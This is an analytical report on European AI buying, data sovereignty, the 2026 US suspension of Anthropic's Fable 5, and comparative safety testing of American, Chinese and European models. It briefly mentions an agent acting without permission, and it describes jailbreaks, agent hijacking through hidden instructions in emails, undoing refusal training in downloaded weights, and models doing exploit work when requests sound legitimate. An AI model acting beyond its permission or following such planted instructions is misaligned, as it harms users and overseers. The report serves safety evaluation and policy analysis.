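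Zhang describes European companies moving toward Chinese models, which suggests that the Act does not strongly protect European developers. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and the Estonian company Floxy reports that its costs fell by about 92% after it switched to DeepSeek-V3. A saving of that size matters far more to most buyers than whether the developer has signed a code of practice. Zhang attributes the trend to low prices and to the fear that Washington could cut off American models, as it briefly did in June.

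## Data location, control and access in European buying decisions

European buyers who ask for "sovereign" AI may want their data processed in Europe, their data kept out of reach of foreign courts, a service that no foreign government can switch off, or a model they can inspect and change. A product can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Most of them depend on who runs the servers and whether the weights are public, so they are a much stronger reason to choose European hosting than European models.

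### Four requirements and four kinds of product

| Requirement | Closed American model | Chinese developer's own app | Chinese weights on a European company's servers | Mistral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data processed? | In Europe, if the seller offers a European region | Usually in China | In Europe | In Europe or the United States through Mistral's service; anywhere if the buyer runs it |
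| Whose authorities can demand the data? | American and European | Chinese | European | European, and perhaps American if Mistral runs it |
| Who can switch it off? | The developer, its cloud partner or the American government | The developer or the Chinese government | The host | Mistral, if it runs the service; no outsider, if the buyer runs it |
| Can the buyer inspect or change the model? | No, beyond any adjustments the seller offers | No | Yes, within the licence | Yes, if Mistral has published the weights |

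A Mistral model meets all four requirements most fully when buyers run it on their own machines. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that most customers run the company's models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. A Chinese open-weight model on the same machines would meet all four requirements equally well.

The right to inspect a model is also of limited use. A buyer with the weights can probe the model without permission, but can't tell from billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer.

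### Data transfers and court orders

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts sending personal data abroad. The easiest legal basis for doing so is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The Commission adopted one in 2023 for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, largely because of American surveillance. A lower EU court upheld the new one in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed. A European company can therefore send personal data to an American developer that has joined the framework, but this could become illegal.

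The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China. A company that sends personal data there normally relies on standard contract clauses, and has to check that Chinese law won't undermine them. This is hard to show, since China requires organisations to assist its intelligence agencies. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was safe from Chinese authorities. Remote viewing counts as a transfer, so the transfer rules apply even if the data is stored in Europe.

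Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a provider under its jurisdiction to hand over data the provider controls, even if the server is in another country. The GDPR does not recognise such an order unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. According to *Cloud*, an article in the German online magazine Digital Magazin, a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that the Act reaches data in European data centres. Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had not happened.

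A court can obtain only data that still exists, so many business customers want developers to delete their prompts immediately. Anthropic does not allow this for every model. It keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This safety measure therefore makes the CLOUD Act a more practical concern for the model's European customers.

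American courts might have jurisdiction over Mistral too, because it does business in the United States. Its European service still allows limited data transfers to subcontractors outside the region.

### Action against DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's app became popular in Europe in January 2025. The company stated in its privacy policy at the time that it stored users' data in China. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

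Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, saying it unlawfully sent data to China. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it from their German stores. South Korea's regulator halted new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. The Czech government banned state bodies from using DeepSeek's services in July 2025, and Australia and Taiwan had already banned them from government devices.

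These measures targeted a service rather than the model behind it. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning expressly excluded DeepSeek models that an organisation runs on its own machines without contacting DeepSeek's servers. A European host of Chinese weights need not send any data to China, so the transfer problem disappears. But the host may still have to consider how the developer obtained its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a company deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. That advice applies equally to American and European models.

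### The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

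On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from both models. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

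The letter cited national security but gave no details. The administration said it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the order kept Europeans from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government accepted a narrow remedy, which suggests that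 the reported flaw was not very serious.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, a limited release in the United States only, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. Sobhan adds that OpenAI did this at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "quite" the best one.

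The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The technical fix was a single new filter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

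Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to broader conditions: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The order was brief, but foreign customers now depend on a continuing arrangement between Anthropic and the US government in which they have no say.

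#### How much European users lost

Some members of parliament in Europe called the American power a "kill switch", and the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned at the VivaTech conference that it threatened progress in mathematics and advanced science. *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that the suspension severely disrupted European laboratories, many of which had built the models into their research.

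That is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. A suspension of the same length would do far more damage now that companies have had months to build products on Fable models, especially if it covered older models too.

The suspension showed that European data centres offer no protection against such an order. Fable 5 also disappeared from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have data centres in Europe. A European company holding a copy of the weights might have had legal trouble too, because controls of this kind can follow an American product after it leaves the country. When he lifted the controls, Lutnick said that nobody needed a licence any longer for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, in a statement quoted by Fox Business'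 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

A company can protect itself fairly cheaply against a short suspension by having a second model ready. Greenberg Traurig advises clients to identify every program that calls a frontier model, directly or indirectly, and to check a replacement against their data and industry rules before switching. But if the replacement is another closed American model, the US government could order its withdrawal too.

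### Procurement law and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Under current EU law, a public authority has to treat eligible bidders equally and can't simply reserve a contract for European companies. American companies generally have the same right to equal treatment for large contracts covered by the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. China has not joined the agreement, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that Chinese bidders therefore can't claim equal treatment. A European company offering a Chinese model that it hosts is still a European bidder. An authority may set requirements for security or data location if they are relevant to the contract.

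The Commission wants to go further for cloud services. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require public bodies to use cloud services that meet one of four levels of independence. It was proposed on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order, so the suspension can't have prompted it. The requirements in the table come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), and the expected shares from *Cloud*.

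| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of government data | Can an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, servers and data in the EU | 70% | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Independent audit, staff in the EU, protection against foreign access and shutdown | 20% | Only if it can show that American orders can't reach the data or stop the service |
| 3 | No foreign control, staff with EU citizenship | 9% | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
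| 4 | Strictest security, no foreign control, effective control over critical software | About 1% | No |

Most government data would therefore stay open to American-owned clouds. A law firm commented on Mondaq that a provider's level would depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. This matters most at level 3, where the Commission could approve a foreign country only if that country has no power to make a cloud provider degrade or interrupt its service. The United States should fail that test, given what it did in June. But the decision would be partly political, and the German news site netzpolitik.org, cited in *Cloud*, thinks the proposal leaves American companies a way to qualify.

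Chinese-owned clouds would have difficulty meeting even level 1. It would require that their home country not make them report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this condition would probably exclude Alibaba's cloud without naming it.

The levels apply to the company that runs the service, not the one that trained the model. At level 2 and above, a provider that uses foreign software would have to block any remote features that could disrupt the service and plan how to replace the software if its supplier failed or a foreign government restricted it. A European host could do this quite easily for downloaded Chinese weights, which need no connection to their developer. It would be harder with a closed American model, because the developer would have to give the weights to a host that could keep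 running them even if the US government objected. Other rules could still restrict Chinese models, such as a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that deals with risky suppliers.

One article does give European models some preference. Public authorities buying AI systems or innovative cloud services would have to give bidders credit for contributing to Europe's cloud and AI industry, including by using software and models developed in the EU. This credit must be "ancillary and not decisive", so it might help Mistral in a close contest but could not make up for a large difference in quality or price. Governments would also aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies, a category that Mistral has outgrown.

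Authorities could also claim an exemption if no certified service was a reasonable alternative or if the cost would be disproportionate. An agency that needs the most capable model could reasonably argue that it qualifies as long as European models remain many months behind.

#### Status and opposition

The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented their draft report on 11 November 2026, and a committee vote is expected in mid-March 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in April, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Ministers took note of a progress report on 1 December, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Ministerstvo*, so national governments have not agreed on a position either. The Act would apply a year after entering into force, and public bodies whose risk assessment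 required them to move to another service would then have up to 12 months to do so. Even if the Act became law in the summer of 2027, some public bodies would not have to move until the summer of 2029. Ministers also debated a separate public procurement act on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

The negotiators want to extend levels 2 to 4 to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* points out that this would cover particular activities, not a company's entire computer system.

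The opponents are mostly non-European companies, which consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A study funded by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. Up to €80 billion of the study's total would fall on the private sector, mainly if the rules were extended to it, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. Without that part, the study's estimate is about €35 billion, about twice the Commission's upper estimate.

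### Mistral as a host for Chinese models

On 11 August 2026, six weeks after Fable 5 returned, Mistral announced three changes to its hosting business. Customers can now choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States, and can pay for guaranteed capacity. Companies can also buy "European Compute Units", multi-year commitments that entitle them to use data centres Mistral builds. Mistral hopes that pooling these commitments will help it finance up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

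The third change was to host other developers' open-weight models, starting with GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai. Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first* notes that Mistral had previously hosted only its own. Mistral has since added the newer GLM-5.3, which outscored Mistral Large 4 on general tests in October. GLM runs under the same regional controls and service guarantees as Mistral's models, so data location and continuity of service give customers no reason to prefer Mistral's.

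A customer could still have reasons to choose a European model. Z.ai might stop publishing weights, or the Chinese government might forbid it to. A foreign government is less likely to block exports of Mistral's models, though Mistral too depends on American chips. Mistral's models may also be better at French, and some public buyers will find using a Chinese model in an official system politically awkward.

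Hosting GLM lets Mistral earn money from customers who want a stronger model than its own on European servers. European policy is moving in a similar direction. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe does not have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it, according to *Cloud*. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to put less effort into its own frontier models. However, the proposed Act still includes research support for frontier AI.

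### What buyers have done

European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the Commission. *Cloud* cites a more recent figure of 13%. ITPro reports that the research company Gartner says a fifth of European computing workloads are moving to local clouds and expects spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure to triple between 2025 and 2027. Both could be true, since local providers can grow quickly without gaining market share if American ones grow just as fast. Gartner's figures also partly describe plans, whereas market shares measure past purchases.

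The Commission has begun to change how it buys its own cloud services. In April 2026 it scored bids on eight measures of sovereignty and awarded contracts to four groups made up mostly of European providers. The contracts cover cloud services in general, so they are weak evidence of which AI models officials will use.

Mistral has customers who value control. The shipping company CMA CGM signed a €100 million deal with it in April 2025, and the bank HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's models on its own systems. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. All three deals came before the June suspension, so they aren't evidence of how buyers responded to it.

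The endorsements in Mistral's August announcement are weaker evidence. Four of the five concern computing capacity, and come from ASML, CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts. Mistral did not say how much capacity any of them had bought. ASML and CMA CGM are also shareholders in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts part-owns another shareholder, the public bank Bpifrance. Of these four, only CMA CGM described a deployment already under way, among thousands of its employees. The fifth endorsement is more for Mistral's hosting than for its models. In it, the chief executive of the software company Factory praises Mistral for letting Factory run open models under strict regional controls.

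Other European companies have chosen Chinese models, including Siemens, which chose Qwen, and Floxy, which chose DeepSeek. There is little public evidence that buyers left American models because of the June order. Contract renewals in 2027 should give better evidence, since many companies would have been unable or unwilling to replace a working system within a few months.

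## Safety testing and safeguards by developer and country

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish far more about their safety testing than Chinese or European developers do, though outside experts give even these three mediocre grades. How well a model resists misuse depends at least as much on how its developer releases it as on how the developer tests it, because most safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not included when someone downloads the weights.

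### Safety frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's grades

In a frontier safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it is watching for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds, often using a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before release. It usually reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model.

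The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of these practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers in AI and governance graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F, averaged them within each area, and averaged the six results. The table gives the July 2026 results overall and for three of the six areas.

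| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
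| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers the tests a company ran, and "safety frameworks" covers the rules it published. "Current harms" combines models' scores on safety benchmarks with real incidents, privacy and military use.

Anthropic's framework got the best grade because it has clear definitions and threat models, puts a named officer in charge and provides for outside reviews. OpenAI tests for the widest range of risks, but its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The company also told the institute that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. The graders could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. They praised Meta's threat modelling, but its framework gives the board no power over releases.

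None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Almost none had let an independent body review its safety evaluations. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) stresses another of the institute's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

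Companies also differ in what they disclose about models in use. Anthropic is the only one of the nine that publishes both its system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a user's request) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious users it has stopped. Alibaba did better in this area than its overall grade suggests. The graders credited it with disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave, and thought it handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission properly.

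The grades partly measure how much a company says about safety rather than how safe its models are. The institute has to take official statements on trust, and the five companies that answered its questionnaire have the five highest scores. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in 2025. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large to come from details like these.

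### Developers without a published framework

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Mistral came last partly because its leaders have consistently played down extreme risks and its models did badly on safety benchmarks. It does publish technical documentation and material on risk in its AI Governance Hub, according to Red Hot Cyber. Mistral signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, so it should also have a framework to show the European Commission if Large 4 is powerful enough for the extra duties to apply.

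DeepSeek's policy of 3 December on when to withhold model weights has since filled part of the gap and would probably have raised its grade.

The index does not cover Moonshot or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The institute, Mistral and Z.ai were among sixteen organisations that promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by 2025, including G42, another Abu Dhabi developer, but not the institute. The omission matters little as long as the institute's Falcon models stay small, since they are unlikely to have dangerous abilities that other free models lack.

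Chinese developers must register their algorithms and complete a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and regulators can fine them up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Regulators focus mainly on illegal and politically sensitive content, and as of June no binding national rule covered extreme risks such as AI-assisted weapons. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers at a Shanghai conference in July generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Several people there argued that American chip controls leave companies with less computing power for safety tests. That may well be true of large test programmes, but writing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy doesn't require that computing power.

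None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also describes compliance as patchy worldwide. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a safety framework that year, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department, according to Wagner and Lindblad in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

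#### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework and also tests models itself. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its monitoring platform, which covers 15 leading developers from China and abroad. The platform gives each model a separate risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control. Each index combines the model's capability with how safely it behaves. A model can therefore be rated riskier than its predecessor just because it is more capable, even if it refuses as many harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, mostly on their practices and documents, so a developer could do well on one scale and badly on the other.

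In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter reported that by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since Concordia had launched a second version of its platform in July.

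A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. This supports similar findings from the American government's tests of Chinese models, which is useful because the United States is a rival with an interest in finding such weaknesses.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

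Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, the most serious of which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

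Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The American score had risen quickly. In a report dated 8 July, CAISI scored Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2's score rose only slightly between the two reports, which suggests a small change in the test or ordinary variation. Most of the much larger American gain therefore probably came from newer models.

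The second test was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that one success does not show how reliably the model could attack a real company.

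A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can afford many attempts. AISI estimates that running the same network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance per attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, the first few failures might alert the security team.

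Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the filters around the American models to measure the models' full ability. The public versions of those models have their filters on, so the scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary attacker compared with its American rivals. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone.

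### GLM-5.2's safeguards

Two weeks earlier, CAISI had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for misuse in more detail. It first gave the model 30 openly malicious requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known methods of bypassing refusals, and those methods often made its answers less detailed.

When the testers gave GLM-5.2 ten technical tasks from ExploitBench without stating a bad purpose, it never refused to build an attack. A model that often refuses openly malicious questions may therefore still do the work an attacker needs. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, so some answers may have been wrong.

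GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its users from agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tested models in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each model and situation, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

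That is a marked improvement on CAISI's 2025 results, when agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. One DeepSeek model also complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. Companies that sell agents have a strong commercial reason to prevent hijacking, because it harms their own customers, but less reason to prevent attacks on strangers. This may be why GLM-5.2 did better at preventing hijacking than at preventing attacks on strangers.

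CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, and tested the American models in their publicly available form. The comparison is fair for anyone who downloads GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's own service might block more requests.

### Why a downloaded model is harder to control

A closed service has several layers of protection. A filter can block a request before it reaches the model, the model can refuse, another filter can block a harmful answer, and staff can look for and ban suspicious accounts. If a layer fails, the developer can fix it for every user at once or take the model offline, and Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5.

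A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards it learned in training. The developer can't monitor a private copy, ban its user, update its safeguards or recall it. AISI adds that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A developer that monitors its service may notice the failed attempts and close the account, but it can't see attempts on a copy that someone runs privately.

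Safeguards on closed models can also improve quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, although it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Open weights make outside testing easier. CAISI could download and test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for access, and AISI researchers use open models for some kinds of safety research. But once anyone can download the weights, a bad result comes too late to prevent the release. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot sold access for 11 days before publishing the weights, so the first results came out four days before the promised deadline. A longer delay would allow fuller testing with little inconvenience to users, but it would help only if the developer was willing to act on the results.

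### Moonshot's and Mistral's measures against cyberattacks

Moonshot and Mistral have tried different ways of limiting how much their open models can help attackers. Moonshot removed attack-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which limits the attack-related knowledge in every copy of the model. Someone who wanted the missing skill would have to train the model in it, which should be harder than undoing a refusal.

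The effect is small, however. On Moonshot's internal exploit test, the score fell from 90.5% to 81%, so the model fails about twice as often but still solves nine-tenths as many problems. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 32% on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably much easier. Running ExploitBench on both versions of K3.1 Pro would be more informative, because the missing data may matter more for the hardest attacks.

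Mistral relies more on refusals. In its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it says is the highest rate among open models, according to news.at. Mistral admits that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. It held back the weights until it finished security testing, and gives a specialised, less restricted version to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, the French telecom group's security arm.

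The 96.6% figure is less impressive beside another of Mistral's claims. The company also advertises that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems on which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Large 4 seems to behave much like GLM-5.2, refusing requests that sound malicious but doing similar technical work when the request sounds legitimate. Security testers need a model that will do this work, but attackers can describe the same work in the same legitimate-sounding terms.

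Limiting the specialised version to partners helps only if that version has skills the public model lacks. If it mainly refuses fewer requests, someone could get a similar model by altering the public weights. In August 2026, Mistral also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter designed to detect unsafe text and images. Responsible hosts can run it alongside Large 4, but attackers with a private copy of the model have no reason to use it.

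Of the two approaches, Moonshot's is better suited to open release because it doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. However, it makes the model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find and repair flaws. Outsiders have not confirmed either company's figure, and the two figures can't be compared directly because one measures a model's capabilities and the other measures its compliance with requests.

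### Open models in cyber defence

Mistral argues that its approach favours defenders. Security teams often have to show that a flaw can be exploited before they can repair it, and closed models may refuse to help with that. Criminals find ways around these refusals. ITPro reports that, on this view, strict filters mainly restrict people who obey the rules.

Lawfare describes a company that ran an open model on its own machines while responding to an attack. The company did in hours what would normally have taken days, and its sensitive data stayed in-house. Using a closed model would have meant sending that data to another company, and the model might have refused to analyse the attack.

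The usual objection to open release is that attackers get the same model as defenders and keep it permanently. A closed developer can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, and AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders would lose that time if a developer openly released a model at the frontier.

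Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different models. An open model no stronger than the tools criminals already have can greatly help a company under attack, and releasing another like it adds little danger. The risk is more likely to outweigh the benefit when a new open model would give attackers a substantially new ability, because large organisations can take months to install security fixes. Vetted access to closed models suits banks and governments, but a small company is unlikely to have applied for it before an attack begins.

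### Country, size and open release

Country is a poor predictor of a company's safety grade. The five American companies average 1.78 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the American scores range from Anthropic's 2.66 to xAI's 0.65, which is below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai and Alibaba also score higher than Meta on current harms, the area closest to how models behave. The Chinese companies score worst where the institute looks for published tests, policies and governance, so part of their deficit is probably due to disclosing less.

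Company size explains even less of the difference in grades. Alibaba and Z.ai have almost identical grades, although Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and Z.ai had only $105 million of revenue in 2025. Meta and xAI did poorly despite having far more money than Mistral, whose small budget may limit how many tests it can run.

Meta had a safety framework by 2025, when it was still publishing the weights of its best models, so open release doesn't prevent a company from having one. Three of the four developers with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share a history of years at or near the frontier, where dangerous abilities appear first and governments ask the most questions. They also had safety researchers long before any law required a framework.

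Open release seems to affect a model's resistance to misuse more than its country of origin does. France's Mistral Large 4, like the Chinese models GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, performs exploit work that closed American models refuse. ITPro has also reported that open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have serious weaknesses to jailbreaks. Closed release makes strong safeguards possible but does not ensure that a company uses them. The Future of Life Institute's graders gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

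CAISI's comparison of safeguards can't fully separate the effect of country from the effect of openness, because all the Chinese models in it were open and all the American ones were closed. Testing Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, and Meta's Muse Spark Open on the tester's own machines, would help show which matters more.

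## How rivalry and lead time affect the choice to slow down

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can slow down to spend more time on safety work and still reach the next level of capability first. If a rival is close behind, slowing down may let the rival overtake it. Researchers were modelling this choice before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down.

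### A race in which safety costs speed

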